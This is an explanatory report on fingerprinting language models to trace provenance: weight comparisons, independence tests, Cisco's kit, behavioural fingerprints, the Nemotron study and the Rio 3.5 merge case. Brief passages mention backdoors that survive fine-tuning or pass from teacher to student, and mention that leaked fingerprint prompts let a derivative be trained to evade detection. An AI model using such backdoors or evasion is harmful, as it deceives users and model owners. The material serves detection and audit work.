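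Another group of methods uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values. Small edits change them only slightly, because adding ΔM to a matrix shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔM.

SELF computes the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues (a related set of numbers, defined for square matrices) of W_QᵀW_K in each layer. Zhang and colleagues report that it identified derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B after quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, with fewer false positives than earlier methods. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues also use singular values of products of attention matrices. Their method is aimed at developers who fine-tune a public model and claim to have trained it themselves.

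Other spectral methods reduce each matrix to a single number. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) takes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values at every layer, then correlates the two models' values from the first layer to the last. This number equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights that average zero, it is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix's size. The method therefore closely resembles an earlier one that correlates standard deviations by layer, which featured in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

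Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that also detects weaker relationships, such as the one between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They report an AUROC of 0.850 for distinguishing such pairs from models of unrelated origin. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of different-size models from one family scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ritch reran the method and got 0.770. But Cisco's Constitution counts different sizes of one family as independent, so under that definition a high score here may reflect a shared recipe without any shared weights. The method perfectly separated the different-size pairs from models fine-tuned from the same base.

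*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models by estimating roughly how many directions each layer's "gate" matrix (part of the feed-forward block) uses. The estimate is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Averaging the estimates within eight bands of depth gives a list of eight numbers for each model, and the similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists.

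The method made no errors on 29 pairs of models. Related pairs, including pruned and quantised models, scored at least 0.91, and unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9 and a slightly different setting, it identified 27 of the 30 related pairs but wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated pairs as related. If the eight numbers were independent and normally distributed, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The numbers probably follow similar curves in many models, so they provide less evidence than eight independent measurements would.

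### Comparing internal representations

A different approach is to run both models on the same texts and compare the numbers their layers produce, called representations. These don't depend on how the weights are arranged, and models of different shapes can have similar ones. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares them using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA computes how similar each text's representation is to every other text's, then measures how closely the two models' patterns of similarity match.

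Tang and colleagues found two problems with this, the first of which is statistical. REEF uses only 200 texts, but each representation has thousands of dimensions, and random vectors that long are nearly perpendicular to one another. In both models, each text therefore resembles only itself, and CKA counts that as agreement. For independent random representations of n texts in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(d + n). With n = 200 and d = 8,192, that is 0.976, the same value they measured in a simulation. A corrected version of CKA gave 0.001.

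Unrelated models still look similar after the correction. Seven of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had corrected similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. The average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the same designs had random weights, so training accounts for much of the resemblance. Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways.

REEF treats model pairs that score below 0.5 as unrelated. With that threshold, it identified all 98 related pairs in the study's main test but also wrongly classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Two newer methods of the same type misclassified 97.9% and 71.4% of the unrelated pairs. A higher threshold would help only partly, because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. On the corrected measure, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

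Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the representation. Their method made no errors on the same pairs, and it still worked after the long further training and the pruning that weakened HuRef. However, the 672 unrelated pairs all come from seven model families, which can be paired in only 21 ways, so they provide much less evidence than 672 independent pairs would.

Ritch's comparison, which combines new runs with published results, shows how the main methods do on the same 150 pairs, the ones that the developers of AWM assembled:

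| Method | AUROC | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner | 0.991 | 96.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.959 | 66.7% |
| HuRef products | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| Direct cosine | 0.86 | 43% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% |

The pairs may favour AWM, since its developers chose them. At least one label also looks wrong. The test set's description lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an NVIDIA model, but that model's own card lists a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model instead. Spanner found no relationship between Qwen2.5-7B and the NVIDIA model, and Ritch counted this as an error.

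### Independence tests

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for calling two models related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models started from independent random weights.

The method uses the arbitrary order of neurons. Before training, the neurons in a block are interchangeable, and standard training methods treat them alike. If the two models are independent, training was therefore just as likely to produce a copy of the first model with its neurons shuffled as the original. The researchers shuffle the first model many times and check whether the original resembles the second model more than the shuffled copies do. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

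A faster version can produce much smaller values:

1. For each block, pair every neuron in one model with a neuron in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible.
2. Check whether the pairing follows the original order, with neuron 1 matched to neuron 1, neuron 2 to neuron 2 and so on. Independent models give a random order. The rank correlation between the pairing and the original order yields a p-value for the block.
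3. Combine the blocks. If L blocks have independent p-values p₁ to p_L, then −2Σ ln pᵢ follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2L degrees of freedom), which gives one p-value for the whole model.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 models that share the 7-billion-parameter Llama design, which make 210 pairs. With the faster version, all 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, including Llama 2 and Llemma, for which HuRef's products showed almost no similarity. The p-values for the independent models compared with Llama 2 were spread between 0.16 and 0.88, as expected. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

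A check for false positives compared two models trained with the same design and dataset but different random starting weights and data order. The exact tests gave no p-value below 0.05 at any of four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens. This is good evidence that similar training doesn't by itself make models look related, although 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a full training run.

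The guarantee holds only if both models have the same architecture and their neurons are still in the original order. Otherwise, the test will miss a real relationship. A second version matches the neurons twice, using the outputs of two different matrices, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It works even if the neurons have been reordered or the architectures differ. Its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs, though it is not an exact one. This version can also compare single layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-1B, a relationship that Spanner missed.

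A tiny p-value shows only that the models are not independent. It can't distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent. Zhu and colleagues also define independence differently from Cisco's Constitution. They count a distilled student as independent of its teacher and two runs from the same seed as dependent, while Cisco counts the student and teacher as related and the two runs as unrelated.

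### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The most accessible tool for an ordinary user is probably Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which is free software. It runs without a graphics card and can compare two models or match one against stored fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. Cisco sells AI security products, so it stands to gain commercially when companies worry about where their models came from.

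The kit works in two stages. The first compares configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If that doesn't settle the matter, the second computes five signals from the weights:

- how the token embeddings are positioned relative to one another;
- how long the embeddings are, which partly reflects how often each token occurred in training;
- the weights of the normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
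- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the cosine similarity of a sample of the weights themselves.

The kit combines these signals into a score between 0 and 1, leaving out any it can't compute, for example because the models have different numbers of layers. It counts models as related if they score 0.70 or more. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do.

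Cisco tested the kit on 111 model pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated, chosen to include difficult cases. The kit got four wrong, all after extreme structural change. In one kind of case, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width. In another, a developer had rebuilt the whole vocabulary and continued training on specialised text. Both kinds involve related pairs, so the kit apparently missed 4 of the 55 relationships (a recall of 93%) and produced no false positives. Cisco calls these errors "fundamental limits of pairwise weight comparison".

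The first stage is harder to defend. Cisco says in its announcement that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related", but also that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. In its Constitution, Cisco says that similar architecture is never enough. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design from different random starts. The first stage would presumably classify these models as related, although they share no weights.

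Cisco's test may be stricter than it sounds. The announcement also says that the kit goes on to compare the weights if two models use the same template but may have separate origins, and the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. Perhaps every setting must match, including minor ones that two teams would rarely choose alike. Even so, anyone can train a new model with a published configuration. An identical configuration is a good reason to compare the weights, and a user who gets a "related" result from the first stage should do that before accusing anyone. If the first stage settled many of the 55 related pairs, the 93% also partly measures how often derivatives keep their parent's configuration.

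### How often an accusation would be wrong

Even an accurate tool can produce many false accusations if real copies are rare. Suppose uploaders declare 1,000 models original, but 20 are copies. A tool with 93% recall finds about 19 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 980 originals, it makes about 10 false accusations, so roughly one accusation in three is wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, it makes 49 false accusations, nearly three in four of its total. At the rates that He and colleagues measured on their larger set, it would make 18 correct accusations and about 44 false ones.

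Cisco's test can't show which of these situations applies to its kit. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors on 56 unrelated pairs would be 0.95⁵⁶, or about 5.7%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 5.2%. To bring the limit down to 1%, Cisco would need about 300 unrelated pairs without an error. AWM's 90 pairs give a limit of 3.3%. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent and typical of those the tool will be used on. Pairs that share a model are not independent, which makes the limits too low. But Cisco deliberately included difficult unrelated pairs, so the kit may well do better on ordinary ones.

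False matches are more likely when a model is compared with a whole database than with a single model. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, an original model compared with 150 possible parents has a 78% chance of matching at least one. A search therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a single comparison. The exact tests of Zhu and colleagues suit searches well where their conditions hold, because a threshold of one in a billion would still have identified all 69 of their related pairs.

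Most declared parents are probably correct, so the main risk in checking them is that the tool misses a real relationship and makes an honest uploader look dishonest. Ritch audited 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models that seemed unrelated to their listed parents, but doesn't claim that the listings are wrong. In an earlier test, Spanner had missed one of 83 documented parent-child pairs, and at that rate about one in 101 correct labels would look false.

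The audit's more convincing findings are models that were much closer to another model than to their listed parent. Eight models from one project listed the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights differed from it by 9.5% and from the base version by only 0.09%. Another repository had "Base-pruned" in its name but contained a pruned copy of the chat version. These look like honest mistakes, but they could mislead users because the chat version has had extra training.

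The base-rate problem strongly supports Cisco's rule that doubtful pairs count as independent. Cisco adds that later reviews and audits can still catch a relationship that the first check missed. Under its evidence standard, a score is not enough to establish a link from the files, and an investigator needs matching hashes, a layer-by-layer comparison or a script that reproduces the derivation. The standard is weaker where it accepts outside analysis merely for being widely cited, because people may cite an accusation widely before anyone has checked it.

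The rule is less suitable for security work. If someone finds a hidden flaw in a popular model, a company needs to know which of its own models might share it. Checking ten unaffected models by hand is much better than missing one that has the flaw, so the company should use a lower threshold and treat doubtful pairs as possibly related.

### What the weights cannot settle

A high similarity doesn't show which model came first, since cos(u, v) and cos(v, u) are the same number. Model A may derive from B, B from A, or both from a third. Ritch lists two methods that use the weights to estimate which came first, but both need models of the same shape. Comparing a third model can sometimes help. In 52 documented chains of three models, Spanner correctly identified the middle one 81% of the time, though this doesn't show which end of the chain is older. An investigator usually needs outside evidence,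 such as dated files or checkpoints saved during training.

Determined alteration can also weaken the signal, so a low similarity doesn't prove that a model is original.

A student model trained by distillation inherits no weights from its teacher unless it started from some of the teacher's layers. In the four cases where Ritch could compare a student with its teacher, the median distance was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models. Cisco's kit will therefore often miss relationships that Cisco's Constitution counts as provenance.

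## Comparing behaviour

An investigator can't compare two models' weights if a company offers one of the models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Weights are also little help when someone suspects distillation. In both cases the investigator needs a behavioural fingerprint, a measurement of outputs whose result should be similar for a model and its derivatives and different for unrelated models.

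The measurements a tester can make depend on their access to the models. Some APIs return only text, while others also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. A tester who receives only text can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times. The suspected parent is often an open-weight model, so the tester can run it in full and use it to design the questions. The parent's developer may also have the training data, which allows another kind of test.

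### Asking a model who made it

The simplest test is to ask a model who developed it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how users did this with Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Its answers named OpenAI, and some people concluded that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT. iFlytek denied this and blamed training data that contained links to OpenAI's site.

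Models commonly misidentify themselves. Li and colleagues found that 7 of 27 models did so. Those models' outputs were unlike those of the models they named, which counts against direct copying but doesn't rule out training on another model's text. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one.

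A model's answer about its identity doesn't depend only on where its weights came from. It can also come from the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) shows that the software for Qwen2.5's chat models inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if nobody supplies another system prompt. A redistributor can change that line without changing the weights. Fine-tuning can also teach a model its original name or a new one. If it doesn't, the model may repeat names that were common in its training text, and the web contains many answers generated by ChatGPT and its competitors.

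A model's answer about its identity also depends on how the question is worded. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would correct a questioner who asked about the wrong identity. Two models, one of them Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, were easier to convince that they were Anthropic's Claude than that they were other models. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are no more reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave and how they behaved.

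One answer is weak evidence of copying. For a rough estimate, take the figure from *Just Ask* of five in 41, or about 12%. Suppose a disguised OpenAI model would always name OpenAI, and 12% of other models would too. An investigator who first put the chance of copying at 1% should raise it to about 8% after one such answer. Asking a hundred times barely helps, because it shows how consistently the model gives the answer but not why.

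An identity test is more useful when it is controlled. The tester removes the system prompt where possible, words the questions neutrally, asks them in several languages, and puts the same questions to the declared parent and some unrelated models. If the suspect model keeps naming an obscure developer and the unrelated models never do, that is a lead, because the web contains little text from that developer's models. A repeated identity test was also part of the dispute over Rio 3.5.

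### Everyday questions

Questions unrelated to identity avoid some of these problems, because nobody has much reason to train a model to answer them in a particular way. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also repeats some odd ones. For example, one might answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender".

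Parikh profiled 94 models by asking each of them up to 96 questions, usually eight times. To identify an unknown model, the method gives each candidate a score, which is the sum over all the unknown model's answers of

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)].

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer during profiling, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a candidate out. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. With 40 answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

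Parikh then checked 96 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Answers from 92 of them matched the advertised model. One endpoint was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but when 94 models were ranked by how closely their answers matched the endpoint's, Maverick came 91st and Google's Gemma 4 came first. The model also identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and the provider's bills matched Gemma 4's token counts. Asking the model its identity was useful here because its answer agreed with two independent kinds of evidence.

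The other three mismatches were less clear. One involved a Mistral model on Mistral's own API, and another changed from run to run. The third was consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning turned off. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model.

The method also has to choose one of the models it has profiled, so it gives a new model the name of its closest match. The company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 under its own brand and hasn't said which base model, if any, it started from. Parikh found that its closest match was Qwen3 235B, and that Qwen3's closest match was Palmyra. The gap to the next candidate was 2.3 units of log-probability per question, wider than the 1.6 typical of endpoints serving the model they advertised. Parikh does not treat this strong resemblance as proof of descent. Writer's API also billed 243 input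 tokens for a one-line question that used 12 on GPT-4o, so hidden instructions may have influenced the answers.

### Fingerprint prompts

If the tester has the parent's weights, a computer can search for questions on which the parent's response is especially distinctive. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, do this with a method called LLMPrint:

1. Choose two tokens and write a prompt asking for a random word.
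2. Add a string of characters to the prompt and adjust it automatically until the parent slightly prefers the first token to the second, and strongly prefers both to everything else. The narrow preference makes the prompt specific to this parent, and the wide gap to other tokens helps the result survive fine-tuning.
3. Repeat for about 300 pairs of tokens.
4. Give the prompts to the suspect and count how often it has the same preference as the parent. If the API returns only text, ask each prompt 100 times and compare how often the two tokens come up.
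5. Do the same with models known to be unrelated, and set the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above their average.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five parent models, 463 fine-tuned models and 230 quantised models. With token probabilities, it detected between 87.5% and 96.7% of derivatives, depending on the parent and the type of change, and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of unrelated models. With text alone, it detected between 81.2% and 98.4% and wrongly flagged at most 1.5%. An earlier method, TRAP, checks for a fixed string that specially designed prompts make the parent produce. On fine-tuned models, with Llama 3 8B as the parent, TRAP detected 59.6% of derivatives but also flagged half of the unrelated models.

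The low false positive rates are less impressive than they seem from the number of models, because every unrelated model was derived from one of the other four parents. Many of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had become much worse at general tasks. Finding the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 60 hours on one graphics card, and a text-only test needs 30,000 queries. The tester also has to keep the prompts secret, since someone who has them can train a derivative to reverse the preferences.

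### Shared wrong answers

Zhang, Safronov and Martin's method, Stemma, looks for mistakes that models share. Two good models will agree on most correct answers whether or not they are related, so a shared unusual wrong answer is stronger evidence that they are. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copies descend from which by looking for shared variants.

Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. It puts each question to the suspected parent four times, rotating the options so that each option appears under every letter. It keeps a question only if the parent picks the same wrong option in most rotations and an unrelated model picks that option less than half the time. It then ranks the remaining questions by how confident the parent is and how rarely the unrelated model agrees, and keeps the top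 40. The suspect answers these in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's. Building the fingerprint requires token probabilities from the parent, but the suspect only has to return text.

The choice of questions can affect how clearly a test separates related models from unrelated ones. On 40 random questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's answer 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21 times. On the 40 questions that Stemma selected, the figures were 39 and 10.

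The main test used 56 public models in seven groups. Each group contained a base model, its chat version and six other derivatives, including merges and quantised copies. The researchers compared each of the 14 base and chat models with every other model, which made 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma's AUROC was 0.967, and it found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested a second set of 1,260 pairs with different system prompts, decoding settings and retrieved documents, where the AUROC was 0.995. The researchers set the threshold for the 1% false positive rate using the same pairs they tested, so the error rate on new models could be higher.

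LLMPrint scored only 0.516 on the main test, barely better than guessing, and three other methods scored between 0.556 and 0.665. Much of the difference probably comes from formatting. The base models received plain text, while most suspects received it inside a chat template, which adds markers and sometimes a system prompt. A method that depends on a narrow preference after an exact string of characters is likely to perform worse under these conditions. When every model received plain text, a simple comparison of next tokens reached an AUROC of 0.988, ahead of Stemma's 0.965, though Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. A separate group measured 95% accuracy for LLMPrint on another set of pairs. These figures therefore depend heavily on how the tester sends the questions, and someone testing an API often can't see what the provider adds to them.

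### Provenance sets

An investigator often has many possible parents to consider. As the previous section explained, testing them one at a time makes a false match more likely. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test a whole pool of candidates together and return a subset, which may be empty:

1. Give the suspect and all the candidates the same 100,000 unfinished sentences and record the next token from each.
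2. Calculate each candidate's distance from the suspect, counting 0 for a sentence where the tokens match and 1 where they differ. A second version compares the tokens' meanings instead.
3. Find the candidate that is furthest below the pool's average distance, allowing for noise. To check whether this could be chance, shuffle the distances among the candidates for every sentence, and repeat 1,000 times.
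4. If a candidate stands out as much in no more than 5% of the shuffles, move the real one into the set and return to step 3 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

Qiu and colleagues state the guarantee as

lim Pr(M\* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α as N → ∞,

where N is the number of prompts, M̂ is the set that the procedure returns, M\* is the set of true ancestors in the pool, and α is the error level, here 5%. So with enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. The theorem makes three assumptions:

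- The tester draws the prompts independently.
- The differences between candidates' distances are not too extreme. This always holds when distances lie between 0 and 1.
- If two candidates are equally far from the suspect on average, the difference between them still varies from prompt to prompt. This excludes candidates with identical outputs.

The first assumption holds only approximately in the experiments, because language models wrote the prompts in batches. The last assumption is a problem in practice because exact copies are common on hubs, so a tester would have to remove duplicates from the pool.

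The guarantee also covers only the candidate that behaves most like the suspect, or several if they are exactly tied, because the proof defines the "true ancestors" as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. It assumes that these are the real ancestors. If the real parent is missing from the pool, some other model will be closest and will count as an ancestor. If the pool contains both a parent and a grandparent, the grandparent is usually further from the suspect, as Qiu and colleagues found, so the proof doesn't cover it.

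The theorem also does not limit false accusations, since a procedure that returned the entire pool would satisfy it. It gives no figure for any particular number of prompts. A second theorem guarantees that the procedure will recover exactly the right set, but only if every ancestor is closer than every unrelated candidate by a fixed gap.

The experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and took their ancestry from the lineage fields on Hugging Face. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the procedure found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. It therefore seldom named an unrelated model, at least among small models with accurate lineage fields.

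The researchers also propose using the first-round p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value supports a developer's claim of originality. The score averaged more than 0.85 for pools with no ancestor. In theory, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when no candidate stands out, which would make the average about 0.5. The procedure therefore seems less likely to name a parent than the theory predicts. That lowers the risk of a false accusation, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of originality. A high score could also mean that the right parent was missing from the pool.

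### Training order

Similar training data can produce similar behaviour without copying. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data.

Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A developer who recorded the order of the training data can take a sample of passages and divide the probability that the suspect model gives each one by the probability from an unrelated reference model, which allows for some passages being easier to predict. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the log of this ratio and the passage's position in training. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect is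 independent, any correlation is due to chance, so the test gives a p-value without a threshold derived from other models. This holds even if the suspect's developer used the same data, because a separate training run would have used a different order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. For six models that were not trained on data in either Pythia order, every p-value was above 0.1. The test also exposed an error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to its documentation, it was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its behaviour matched the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

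This test gives the strongest statistical evidence of any behavioural method, but few people can use it because most developers don't publish their training data, let alone its order. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The correlations are also tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test may need millions of tokens. It works best with token probabilities, but it still gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo-7B using only text, with one reply to each of 3 million prompts.

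A significant result shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the developer's training run. It may not distinguish a fine-tuned copy from a distilled student, because the researchers also detected traces of training order in model-generated text. A student trained on enough of that text might pick up the same traces, though the researchers didn't test this.

### The Nemotron study

Chang and colleagues' August 2026 study of NVIDIA's Nemotron models is useful because it applied both weight and behavioural fingerprints to the same family. NVIDIA documents which Nemotron models it built from Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama and which from its own, so the researchers could check whether the fingerprints agreed with the documentation.

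Cisco compared weights with its Model Provenance Kit, using a catalogue of 184 models. Its partner VAIL compared behaviour, using a catalogue of 1,159. VAIL runs each model on fixed input tokens and records the scores it gives to possible next tokens. It then approximates the relation between inputs and scores with a matrix and uses the sizes of its eigenvalues as the fingerprint. Because the method needs these scores, it requires more access than many APIs provide.

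The researchers calculated Qwen's share of each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) and averaged the shares by documented ancestry:

| Origin of the weights | VAIL: models | VAIL: Qwen share | Cisco: models | Cisco: Qwen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1% | 22 | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 10 | 20.4% | 9 | 11.9% |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9% | 6 | 0.0% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | | *14.9%* | | *12.0%* |

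Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups at random 100,000 times, an ordering this strong came up once for VAIL and never for Cisco. These results probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because many of the models are not independent but are different sizes or versions from one series.

Models from Google and Meta served as a comparison. Under VAIL's method, Qwen models were exactly as common among the neighbours of Google's models as in the catalogue, and much rarer among the neighbours of Meta's. Qwen's popularity alone therefore doesn't explain the Nemotron result.

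Individual models varied widely around these averages. Under VAIL, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen weights and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's weights. These ranges overlap so much that a model's Qwen share can't show which group it belongs to. The study provides good evidence that traces of ancestry survive in a group of models, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

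The two methods disagree about the models built on NVIDIA's own weights, perhaps because of the Qwen-generated training data. But these groups contain only nine and ten models. Running both methods on one catalogue would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different catalogues. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with Qwen's text and one without.

Chang and colleagues don't claim that Qwen weights caused every resemblance, or use the results to label any individual pair of models as related. They also draw no conclusions about where the training data came from, whether Alibaba has any access to the models, or whether the models are secure. Cisco recommends using fingerprints to decide which models to investigate further, which seems about right for evidence of this strength.

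### What behavioural likeness shows

Two models may behave alike because one inherited the other's weights, one learned from the other's outputs (distillation), both learned from a third model, or both were trained on similar data. Comparing weights can often identify the first case. If the weights don't match, any of the other three could explain the similar behaviour.

There is little evidence that behavioural tests can detect distillation when the student model did not also start from the teacher's weights. Stemma's test set includes "distilled" models, but each started from the weights of the model that the researchers count as its relative. For example, one is a Mistral model trained on text from a DeepSeek model, and the researchers treat Mistral as the correct answer. Success on such cases shows that the fingerprint survives this kind of training, not that it can identify the teacher.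 A developer that suspects someone distilled its model through an API may do better to search its own logs, since distillation usually takes a great many queries.

Licence obligations depend heavily on why two models behave alike. A licence on a parent's weights can apply to a model that inherited them. Distillation may copy no weights, so the teacher's developer would have to rely on terms that restrict the use of outputs. Two developers who used the same public data or the same teacher generally have no obligations to each other. Someone who alleges a breach therefore has to rule out the innocent explanations, which can't be done from behavioural similarity alone.

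The reason two models behave alike matters less for safety. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially built backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student. Shared data could also give two unrelated models the same flaw. If a serious flaw turns up in one model, the models that behave like it are therefore worth testing too.

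## Cases of misattributed models

Accusers have compared both weights and behaviour in public disputes over who made a well-known model, and at least one of their accusations was wrong. Two of these disputes concerned models that a government had backed as home-grown, so they drew press coverage and quick replies.

### Rio 3.5

In April 2026, the city of Rio de Janeiro presented the Rio 3 Open model family as a step towards AI that did not depend on foreign platforms. The president of IplanRio, the city's IT company, said openly at the time that the team had modified Qwen, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy* (2026), an analysis by a Brazilian programmer. IplanRio published Rio 3.5 Open 397B on Hugging Face in June.

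The original card for Rio 3.5 seems to survive in a copy of the repository under another account, Manusagents' *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. In the card, IplanRio named itself as the developer, described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B" and thanked the Qwen team. It did not mention Nex-N2-Pro. Nex-AGI, a lab at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, had made Nex-N2-Pro by further training the same Qwen model, mainly for programming and other long tasks.

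Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), published on GitHub on 14 June, claims that Rio's weights were about 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen, with no sign of any training by IplanRio. The lab also accused IplanRio of presenting the model as original. That overstates the case, because AkitaOnRails found that the model card had listed Qwen as the parent since its second version. However, IplanRio had left out Nex-N2-Pro.

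An ordinary weight comparison would not have exposed the omission. A genuine fine-tune of Qwen resembles both Qwen and Qwen's other fine-tunes, so the three models would have had similar weights even if the card had been complete. Comparing Rio with its declared parent would have correctly shown that the two were related.

Nex-AGI instead compared how far each model had moved from Qwen. If Rio is a merge, then

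Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen,

where α is Nex's share. Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

Rio − Qwen = α(Nex − Qwen).

For example, if a weight is 0.100 in Qwen and 0.200 in Nex, a merge with α = 0.58 makes it 0.158. A single weight can't show that a model is a merge, because some α will always fit it. But a tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) can contain millions of weights, which must all fit the same α.

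Let Rᵢ be the difference Rio − Qwen for the i-th weight in a tensor, and Nᵢ the difference Nex − Qwen. The least-squares estimate, which makes Σ(Rᵢ − αNᵢ)² as small as possible, is

α = Σ RᵢNᵢ / Σ Nᵢ².

The cosine between the two lists of differences measures how good the fit is. It is 1 if Rio lies exactly on the line through Qwen and Nex. It should be much closer to 0 if IplanRio trained Qwen separately, because two separate training runs usually change the weights in different directions.

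AkitaOnRails gives the values that Nex-AGI reported:

| Part of the model | α | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (blocks of which only a few run for each token) | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

These values also count against a more innocent explanation, that IplanRio fine-tuned Nex-N2-Pro and forgot to credit it. In that case, Rio − Qwen would contain all of Nex − Qwen plus some further change, and α would be close to 1. To lower α to 0.58, fine-tuning would have had to undo about 42% of Nex-AGI's changes evenly across all 60 layers, which merging does in one step.

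Nex-AGI puts the match at "thousands of standard deviations", a number that is large mostly because the tensors are large. The cosine between two unrelated random lists of 10 million weights has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so a cosine of 0.99 is more than 3,000 standard deviations from zero. The lab also compared other fine-tunes, which it says do not fit as blends. This comparison is more informative because separate fine-tunes of one model may not be as unrelated as random lists.

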